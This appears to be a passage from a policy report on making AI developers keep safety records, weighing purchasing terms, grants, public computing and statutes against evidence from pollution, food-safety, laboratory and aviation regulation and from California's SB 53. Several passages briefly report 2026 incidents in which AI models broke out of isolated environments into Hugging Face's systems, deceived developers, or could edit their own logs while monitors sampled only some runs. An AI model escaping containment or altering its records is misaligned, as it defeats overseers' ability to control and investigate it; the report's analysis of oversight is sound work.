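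A purchasing rule could also help people outside government. Developers sell much the same models to everyone, so a promise to keep a model's tests would help anyone who later needed to investigate it. But M-26-04 has large gaps. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it there, and it does not require agencies to cover models they get under free, open-source licences. When an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on the developer's cooperation. The memo also expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

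Anthropic's dispute with the government tested how much pressure a large customer can apply. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to agree that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

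Anthropic warned investors that it may lose material revenue over this, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, so a developer can reject a contract term it strongly objects to and still do well. It would have much less reason to reject a term about keeping logs, and might accept one just to avoid a dispute.

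### Public computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as an NSF-led pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a similar public computing cluster, CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027. Both could require a safety-data plan with each application for computing time. NAIRR could add this requirement fairly soon by changing its terms, but CalCompute has to be built first.

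This route has one advantage over grants, which is that the operator of a computing cluster can record who ran what, when and for how long, without relying on the researcher. The operator can also refuse further computing time to a project that has not deposited its records. A missing deposit would be about as easy to detect as a late report.

However, frontier developers don't need the public computing time. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the NAIRR pilot as contributors, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's own computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A condition on public computing would therefore mostly affect academics and perhaps some small companies. It would improve records of training runs on public machines, but not of the frontier developers' runs, which matter most.

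### A direct statutory duty

A statute can bind a developer that wants nothing from the government. The power of legal restrictions was clear in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. After the February order, by contrast, the company had lost only federal customers.

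A duty on all frontier developers would also stop any of them from gaining an advantage by keeping less data. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Fable while explaining why Anthropic's growth slowed. If customers avoid developers that keep more of their data, each developer has a reason to resist a contract term that its rivals have not accepted.

This route is slow. New York dropped its clause on test records before it took effect, the EU postponed its logging rules, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Officials might move faster by using existing powers to set what developers' documents must contain, if those powers also cover record-keeping. A statute also needs a threshold, and a developer just below it would have no duty.

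### Matching the route to the records

| Records | Most suitable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by academics and non-profits | Research grants | The funder can pay for storage and compare projects |
| Training runs on public machines | Public computing | The operator can log the runs itself |
| Officials' use of a model | Government purchasing | The agency is a party to the contract and can demand its own logs |
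| A developer's training, testing and internal use | Statutory duty | The developer can refuse any offer of money |

The records in the last row would have mattered most in the incidents of 2026. Purchasing terms could cover some of them, particularly tests of models the government buys, but a developer could avoid those terms by giving up the contract. The other routes are worth using in the meantime because they are quicker and would show which form questions work.

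Once a statute imposes the requirement, "record-keeping duty" is a more accurate term than "grant condition". A scientist can turn down a grant and carry on with the research, whereas a developer could avoid the duty only by staying below the threshold. The developer would get no money in return, and would face fines or a court order instead of the loss of an award.

NSF won't review a proposal without a data management plan, so scientists have to write the plan before the project produces any data. A statute could keep this useful feature of the grant system by forbidding a developer to start a large training run or release a model until it had filed a plan. The plan would then be something like a condition of a licence, and a regulator could enforce the filing without inspecting any logs. The regulator would still need inspections to make sure the developer then kept the records.

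## When has mandatory planning changed conduct in other industries?

US law requires meat processors, chemical plants and many factories to write their own safety or pollution plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. A company writes, and usually has to follow, its own plan for reaching a public goal, and the regulator doesn't prescribe specific actions or results. A safety-data plan would be a small example of this approach.

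Mandatory planning has had mixed results in other industries. Required plans seem to have reduced pollution, and food became safer even though many food safety plans were poor. But a British military aircraft caught fire and exploded after engineers had spent nearly four years on a document meant to identify such dangers. In laboratory testing and aviation, where investigators depend heavily on records, companies don't get to decide which records to keep.

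### Why regulators ask for plans

A regulator that can measure harm cheaply can set a limit, such as a maximum level of emissions, and let companies decide how to meet it. If companies work in similar ways, the regulator can require a particular technology. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules make most sense when neither approach is possible. Meat, for example, sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive, and processors differ so much that no single method would suit them all.

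AI developers fit this description fairly well, since nobody can measure a rare disaster before it happens and developers' methods change within months. But keeping records is much simpler than running a safe slaughterhouse. An inspector can check whether last year's test transcripts still exist, so a regulator could simply order developers to keep them. A plan would be more useful for details an outsider could not specify in advance, such as which of a developer's internal systems produce logs worth keeping.

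Whether a company plans seriously depends on what it expects to gain. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning has a known cost, but the company learns only afterwards whether it would profit from carrying out the plan. This gives four cases:

- The company expects planning to pay for itself, and carrying out the plan turns out to be profitable. No rule is necessary.
- Carrying out the plan would be profitable, but the company doesn't expect enough profit to justify the planning. A rule that only requires planning is enough.
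- The company plans voluntarily, then discovers that it would lose money by carrying out the plan. The regulator has to enforce the plan.
- The company expects too little from planning and would also lose money by carrying out the plan. The regulator has to enforce both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Enforcing only the plans that companies choose to write can discourage planning. In one of their examples, a company has a 10% chance of discovering a way to save $1 million by planning. Planning is therefore worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the company is better off not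 planning.

New York's AI law creates a mild version of this incentive, because the state can penalise large developers only for breaking record-keeping promises they choose to make. Many of the most useful records, such as transcripts of crashed test runs, probably fall under the fourth case.

### Pollution-prevention plans

In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, environmental campaigners seemed likely to win a state law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006), industry negotiated with the campaigners to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989.

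The Act requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to track them through their factories, look for ways to use less, and write a plan. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but companies don't have to follow it, and the public can't read it. The law relies on companies discovering that they can save money by using fewer chemicals.

Many facilities seem to have acted on their plans. In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. The state reported that companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and attributed at least part of the decline to the Act. It also reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but the Act may explain only some of that, because many other New England states without comparable programmes also cut emissions by more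 than the national average.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a much better comparison, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Fourteen states had adopted planning rules of this kind in the 1990s, and Bennear compared changes at plants subject to the rules with changes at plants elsewhere. The plants that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source.

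This is the best evidence that a planning rule can change what companies do, and the studies of research data plans offer nothing comparable. But it doesn't come from a randomised experiment. States that adopted the rules may have been getting tougher on polluters in other ways at the same time, and the data came from the companies' own reports. A measurable difference could also be too small, or fade too quickly, to justify the cost of the planning.

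The effect may depend on whether regulators can check the companies' own reports. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that fees and penalties in states' pollution-prevention programmes changed releases only for chemicals that were easy to monitor. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, apparently an earlier version, likewise found that the programmes' effect depended on whether regulators could verify the reported releases.

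### Food and chemical safety

Food companies have to follow their plans as well as write them. Under the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points system, a meat processor lists what could go wrong at each stage and chooses the points where it can control those hazards. It then sets a limit for each point and records whether it stays within it. The US Department of Agriculture adopted the rule requiring this system in 1996, and its inspectors can see both the plan and the records.

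Many of the early plans were bad. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth, just under 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the company had not finished analysing its hazards. The rate across all plants was lower if the department chose plants it already suspected, but the problem was not rare.

The USDA had inspectors at every plant. They could see whether workers followed the plan, but they didn't know enough about microbes to judge whether it was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees seafood, visited each fish processor only once a year. In about half the visits, the production line the inspector had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could review only paperwork. Three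 years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply with it.

Food nevertheless became safer. The USDA found 10% to 60% less *Salmonella* than before the rule, depending on the product, and the combined rate of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. It is hard to say how much the plans contributed, because the department also began testing meat for bacteria against set limits, and a processor with a good plan could still fail the test. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures don't account for other possible causes.

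The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required companies to plan for the safe handling of dangerous chemicals since 1992. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the rule.

### Rules that specify the records

Laboratories that test chemicals for safety also write a plan, called a protocol, before each study, but the law separately requires them to keep the evidence. Regulators imposed these rules, known as good laboratory practice, after a series of scandals in the 1970s. The worst involved Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois contractor that tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for their manufacturers. In 1976, FDA inspectors examined the raw data behind its finished reports and found that staff had made up results. A jury convicted three former managers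 of fraud in 1983.

The FDA's rules took effect in 1979, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its own in 1983. Under the EPA's current version, which appears in eCFR's *Reporting of study results*, a laboratory must:

- describe in its final report the procedures in the approved protocol and any changes to them
- keep all raw data, along with letters and other documents about how to interpret the results
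- store everything in an indexed archive that only authorised staff can enter, under one named person
- have a quality assurance unit keep copies of protocols, records of its own inspections and a master schedule of studies
- keep the records for at least five or ten years, depending on why it ran the study
- transfer its archive to the study's sponsor if it goes out of business

The quality assurance unit must be independent of the scientists who run the study. Inspectors can compare the unit's master schedule of studies with the archive, which makes it harder to hide a study by leaving it out of the archive. In the hypothetical coding-agent case, an equivalent schedule would have listed all 500 runs, including the 40 that crashed. A developer that had deleted those 40 transcripts would at least have had to explain why they were missing.

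Laboratories also have a strong reason to comply, because the EPA can refuse to rely on a study that breaks the rules. The manufacturer may then have to pay for another one. AI developers generally don't need a regulator to accept their tests before they release a model, so a similar rule would need some other penalty. Good records also don't guarantee good science, since a laboratory can keep complete records of a badly designed study.

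Aviation relies even less on plans. Airliners carry recorders that automatically capture flight data and cockpit sound. Regulators decide which measurements the recorders must take, how many hours they must hold and what kind of crash they must survive, and an airline's safety plan can't reduce these requirements.

An automatic recording can still be lost if the retention period is too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of audio, and nobody switched it off in time after the plane landed, so it recorded over the audio from the accident. Congress passed a law that year requiring recorders that hold 25 hours.

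Aviation also offers a partial answer to the privacy objection. US law bars accident investigators from publishing cockpit recordings but lets them release relevant parts of a transcript. This gives pilots some protection without requiring the recordings to be deleted.

AI developers could copy much of this. Software can save a transcript automatically, where neither the agent nor the testing team can alter it. But a detailed list of required measurements would need frequent revision for AI agents, whereas one for airliners remains useful for years because every airliner has an altitude and a speed. A sensible compromise might be to set fixed rules for basic records, such as test transcripts, and use plans for the rest.

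### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft called XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But a military board of inquiry used photographs and recording equipment from the site to conclude that the fire probably started when fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe.

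The RAF's Nimrod also had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the later official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

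A risk assessment can make even a catastrophic danger look acceptable if it rates the danger as unlikely enough. The ministry's team classed the risk of this kind of fire on the aircraft as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who had led the team, told a coroner that the assessment had graded an explosion in the compartment concerned as "improbable".

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately didn't tell the Ministry of Defence how many it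 had left that way. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and many of them treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The document still had some value, because the hazard was on BAE's list and a reader who went through the open items might have asked about it.

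Nimrod shows how a safety document can fail but not how often this happens. Wilkinson reviewed a paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson that criticized safety cases, and thought it gave too much weight to this one disaster and had not shown that safety cases don't work. There may be little good evidence either way. *Safety Cases* (2020) still raised the question of which research methods could establish whether safety cases achieve their purpose.

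### How plans turn into paperwork

Copying is the easiest way to comply with a planning rule without planning. Regulators encourage it when they publish detailed guidance, even if the guidance is optional. The FDA told seafood companies that following its guidance would probably produce an acceptable plan, but that a company using other methods had to show scientifically that they were adequate. A cautious company would naturally copy the guidance. This may be fine if the guidance suits the factory, but an inspector can't tell from the plan's text whether anyone considered that.

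AI developers could copy from one another in the same way. Once a regulator had accepted one developer's plan, lawyers at other companies would have good reason to borrow its wording. The developers might then all promise to keep "evaluation logs", even if one kept full transcripts and another kept only scores.

Plans also become a formality when officials review only the document. Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, included "audits of process only" among the faults of safety cases. Such an auditor checks that the company held the right meetings and collected the right signatures, but doesn't check whether the aircraft leaks. The AI equivalent would be an auditor who confirms that a retention policy exists but never asks to see a transcript that the policy covers.

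Companies may also leave hazards they would rather not fix out of their plans. As Coglianese and Lazer point out, regulators ask companies to plan because companies know their own hazards best, but the hazards an outsider would miss are also the easiest for companies to hide. For example, only the developer may know that its agents can edit their own logs. If fixing this is expensive, the developer has a reason to leave it out of a plan that a regulator will read.

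Finally, the people who write the plan may not be the people who do the work. The Nimrod safety case had too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and the ministry put a relatively junior person in charge of the case. Haddon-Cave later warned organisations that have to use contractors not to "outsource" their thinking.

Something similar could easily happen at an AI company without any dishonesty. A policy team promises to keep transcripts for three years, but nobody tells the engineer whose clean-up script deletes them after 30 days. The company then breaks its plan from the first month, and may not find out until an investigator asks for the transcripts.

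### What planning can reveal

Planning can also uncover problems that nobody had a reason to look for. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a company may miss an improvement that would save it money, because looking for one is expensive and usually turns up nothing. A planning rule requires the company to look. In Massachusetts, 80% of facilities carried out projects they weren't required to, which suggests that planning uncovers such improvements fairly often.

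Information can change managers' priorities too. In 1986 Congress required companies to report their releases of toxic substances. Coglianese and Nash describe managers who were shocked to learn from the first reports that their companies were at or near the top of the EPA's list of polluters. The companies responded with new goals, training and monitoring. Congress mainly wanted to inform the public, and a confidential plan would not produce the same embarrassment. But the managers' surprise shows that managers may know little about their own company's conduct.

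To state in a plan how long it keeps each kind of record, an AI developer would have to ask every team what it deletes and when. It might discover that nobody had set a period for reinforcement learning transcripts, or that an outside tester held the only copy of some network logs. Such gaps would be much easier to fix if the developer found them before an investigation rather than during one.

A plan could also give staff more authority. An engineer who wants money to store transcripts of crashed runs has a weak case if the only argument is that they might be useful one day, but a much stronger one if a senior manager has signed a promise to keep them. This seems plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the benefits of searching. The closest example is quality assurance units in laboratories, which get their authority from specific legal duties, not just from a plan.

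### From thousands of factories to a few AI companies

The small number of frontier developers would make a planning rule much easier to supervise. The USDA oversaw several thousand plants, and the two federal rules on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 and 15,000 facilities. A regulator with perhaps ten companies could read every plan and even approve each one before it took effect, as Canada did for fish processors. It would still need staff who understood how developers train and test models, and would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

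However, ten companies are far too few for a study like Bennear's. Even if researchers inspected every archive before and after the rule, they could not easily separate the plan's effect from that of an incident or a lawsuit.

Independent checking is harder to apply to AI safety records. An inspector can measure pollution or *Salmonella* without relying on the company's plan, but a deleted transcript may leave no trace. The nearest substitute is a separate list of the jobs that ran, like a laboratory's master schedule. The software that assigns jobs to a developer's computers probably produces such a list already. An inspector could compare it with the archive, though the developer would control both unless someone else held a copy.

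Developers also have less to gain than the Massachusetts factories did. A factory that uses fewer chemicals spends less on buying and disposing of them. A rule would mainly add the records that AI developers find least useful, since they would probably keep the useful ones anyway. The Massachusetts companies had also just avoided a ban on many of their chemicals, which may have helped them take planning seriously. A law that required developers to plan but not to follow their plans would therefore probably achieve less than the Massachusetts Act.

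Slow review is another difficulty. Coglianese and Lazer worried that a food company might have to wait years for officials to review a changed plan. An AI developer might change its training software several times in one year, so a plan that named particular systems could be out of date before anyone had reviewed it. An inspector would have little to check in a plan vague enough to stay accurate through every change.

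Developers can at least start a safety case early. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise recent proposals for AI safety cases because most concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. In older safety-critical industries, engineers are supposed to begin the safety case at the start of development and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this practice, AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already believes.

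Starting late does even more damage to record-keeping than to safety arguments. Engineers can sometimes repair a weak safety argument by running more tests before release, but they can't recover deleted transcripts. A developer could write its plan before a large training run, as laboratories write a protocol before a study, though it might object that this would reveal its schedule.

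## Have mandatory documents changed what AI developers do?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to the same companies that a safety-data plan would cover, so its first eleven months are the closest available test of such a requirement. Developers have clearly published documents under the law. The evidence on whether those documents have become more specific is mixed, and there is almost no evidence on whether developers keep records they would not otherwise have kept.

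### The documents that appeared

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans under the law, publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The dates for the other developers come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that could still be found. xAI published a retitled framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. Google DeepMind and Meta revised theirs in April 2026, and OpenAI published a new one on 28 May.

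All five companies already had a voluntary framework, so the law is only a small part of why these documents exist. Anthropic describes much of its new framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers comply if they already publish the information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model. Companies that already published thorough system cards therefore didn't need to change their reporting.

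The law may still have stopped developers from publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Some of that fall reflects new questions and newly included companies. But if voluntary disclosure was declining, a law that kept it steady would have had an effect that comparing documents from before and after the law would not show.

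Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, one to comply with the law and one setting out the company's own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. A company with two documents can put its firmest promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them is less likely to bring a penalty. Neither company has said this was its aim, and both describe the voluntary document as a place to go beyond the law. It would still matter which document contained a promise to keep records.

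### What developers promise about records

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* has no section on record-keeping and gives no retention period for any record. It mentions "detailed logging" as one of the protections for unreleased model weights (a model's parameters), and says that OpenAI may log the granting of access to them. These logs would help to catch someone who stole the weights, but they wouldn't help someone find out what an agent did during a test.

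The section on incidents has a similar gap. OpenAI says that its response teams will determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and gather relevant information for any report to the authorities, but it doesn't say which transcripts or logs will still exist when the teams start work. It also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This record would be useful, but OpenAI could write it without keeping the test transcripts it was based on.

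A developer could easily include more. METR (2025) published an example framework for companies to adapt, and its table of contents has a heading for record-keeping. OpenAI's public framework also serves as a summary of a fuller, private document that it prepares under the EU's Code of Practice. That document may cover record-keeping, but the public can't hold OpenAI to it.

OpenAI's security promises are also hard to test. According to the framework, the company runs its models in isolated environments, restricts outgoing connections by default, and monitors the environments continuously. Less than two months later, it disclosed that models had broken out of such an environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on the year's incidents, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases. The framework may still have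 been accurate, since restrictions can fail and a company can continuously monitor a sample. A promise to save the transcript of every run would have been much easier to check.

Anthropic says in its announcement that its framework covers how it assesses and reduces several kinds of catastrophic risk, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The announcement doesn't list record-keeping. According to Zhu, however, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers can't compare the texts to check the changes it describes.

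Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer on a point close to record-keeping before SB 53 applied. Version 2.0 listed the sources that its monitoring of released models would draw on, but version 3.0, from September 2025, referred only to "post-market monitoring". Zhu sorts the commitments in all these documents into nine categories, such as evaluation methods, disclosure and security, but has no category for record-keeping or retention. Zhu's study, the most detailed on how the frameworks have changed, therefore doesn't count any developer's promises to keep records.

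### How the wording changed

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. The table shows the latest revision among those pairs for each of the five companies. Zhu separately traced a smaller April 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, which weakened four commitments and added one.

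| Document and date of the new version | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 of 42 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |
| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 of 27 |
| Meta's framework, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 of 81 |
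| xAI's framework, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all twelve pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. That figure excludes new commitments, which are the most obvious way for a document to become more demanding. Developers completed six of the twelve revisions after SB 53 took effect, and those six contain 117 changes for the worse and 166 strengthened or new commitments. But without Meta, the totals are 106 changes for the worse and 96 for the better. These counts treat every change as equal, so a new promise to hold an annual meeting can offset a dropped promise to pause training.

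Some documents became less specific. In December 2025, xAI promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. By June 2026, it had replaced that number with a general statement that it would apply acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security". The old threshold was lenient, but an outsider could have checked it. Meta changed its rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and noted the change in its changelog.

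Anthropic's largest revision is harder to classify. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. The company also introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess overall risk in more depth than a system card. These reports could lead staff to write down reasoning they would otherwise only have discussed in meetings, and they are probably the best candidate for a new record in any of the five companies' documents. But SB 53 did not require them, because they are part of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

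Readers often can't learn about such changes from the developer's own account of the revision. Where developers gave an account, they did not clearly identify 64% of material changes. They did not mention 30% at all, and for the other 34% they mentioned the general type of commitment but left the reader to work out what had changed. Anthropic did not mention, in an account of more than 14,000 words, that its February revision ended a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

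Developers clearly announced 30% of weakened commitments and 48% of strengthened ones. The gap nearly disappears if a general mention counts as an announcement, so there is little sign that developers hid the weakened commitments outright. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and suggests that changelog writers may be more eager to describe what they added.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but the figures show no improvement. Zhu could not find a published account from xAI of any of its revisions, including the one in June. Zhu does not allege a breach, and the law does not define "material modification".

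A notable weakness of the study is that one version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first round of coding and then did most of the reliability checks on it. Two other Claude models coded only a sample of fifty commitments, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes. The models disagreed fairly often about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, though the overall rates hardly changed when different models did the coding.

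### Summaries of training data

California's AB 2013 is closer in form to a data management plan than SB 53 is, because it requires short answers on a fixed list of topics. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a high-level summary of their training data. The topics include the sources, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

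*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined filings by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three had filed, and Anthropic's summary was the most detailed, but none was specific enough. The paper dates from the month the filing requirement took effect, so later filings may be better. xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it would have to disclose trade secrets.

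Developers' answers are vague partly because AB 2013 requires them only to describe the dataset as a whole. A musician who wants to know whether a developer used a particular song needs to search the dataset, or at least ask whether the song is in it. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch a "specification gap", meaning that the required disclosure could not achieve its purpose even if every company complied perfectly.

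A false description would also be hard to expose. An inspector who doubts a food label can test the product. Someone with access only to a finished model can sometimes get it to reproduce a document from its training data, but the document may have been used even if the model doesn't reproduce it. Showing that a developer listed all its sources is even harder, because the investigator has to guess what might be missing.

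The European Commission's template for the same purpose, published in July 2025, is more demanding on one point. It requires developers to list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10% by volume. A developer can describe its sources as "publicly available web data" from memory, but to produce that list it needs either a record of what it collected or the data themselves. A specific enough question can therefore force a company to have a record when it answers.

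The effect may not last, because the template doesn't oblige developers to keep the underlying data once they have published the list. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary for an older model is not yet a breach. Counting how many developers have filed, and how many domain lists look complete, would test short forms better than anything California's law offers.

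### Alleged breaches and enforcement

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity ability. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. The company read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Publishing the framework made the accusation possible, which is a benefit, but the text was too ambiguous to settle the dispute.

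The serious incidents later in the year mostly fell outside the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, considered that a mistake. *Deviant Machines* similarly concludes that nearly all the incidents it examines fell outside the law. For example, SB 53 requires developers to report that a model deceived them only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

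California has nevertheless acted against OpenAI. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

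The state could learn far more about OpenAI's records from the investigation than from the framework. An investigative subpoena can compel a company to hand over any documents it has, even if it never promised to keep them. Litigation also gives a company a strong reason to stop deleting records. If OpenAI's archive for 2026 turns out to be unusually complete, the lawsuit will be a more likely explanation than the disclosure law.

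### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires documents from a much larger group of companies. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law on software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Nobody could say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that uses no such software has nothing to post, and the law leaves employers to decide whether their software helps "substantially" enough to count.

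Enforcement did little to clear this up. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

For most of the employers checked, therefore, the first result, that a document appears, did not happen, or at least nobody could confirm that it did. Frontier developers have done much better, probably because they are few and well known. A company that trains a famous model can't plausibly claim that the law doesn't apply to it.

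The city's law had a better chance of creating records than SB 53 does. Auditors calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, so someone must have data on the candidates. But the rules let some employers rely on data pooled from other employers, or on test data if there isn't enough real data. An employer might post an audit without keeping any new records on its own candidates, and the number of posted audits can't be used to tell how often that happened.

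### Looking for new records

No published evidence shows that a developer has kept a log, transcript or dataset because these laws required it to publish a document. The lack of such evidence is weak evidence that this never happens, because outsiders can count frameworks and compare their wording but rarely know which records a company used to delete.

*Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing "petabytes of agent activity logs", which would take months, and was notifying dozens of third parties. OpenAI had evidently kept a great many logs, but that doesn't settle whether its framework led it to do so. The framework contained no promise to keep them, and OpenAI's engineers may have had their own reasons for storing them.

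Outsiders can sometimes detect events that a developer has not disclosed. Transluce's data moved the earliest known activity by the agents behind the 2026 incidents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. This was possible because agents leave traces on other people's systems. Saving test transcripts leaves no such traces, so outsiders can't detect in the same way that a developer has quietly started doing it.

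Even the documentation that companies publish for customers is incomplete. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, found that Google's cloud platform keeps audit logs for 30 to 400 days by default, depending on the type of log, while OpenAI's public documentation gives no period for its own. A researcher could check these pages every few months to see whether a period had got longer, but developers rarely have one for training and internal testing.

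Employees could fill some of this gap, since SB 53 protects whistleblowers. But if the developer's framework didn't cover record retention, an engineer who saw a colleague delete last month's transcripts would have no broken commitment to report.

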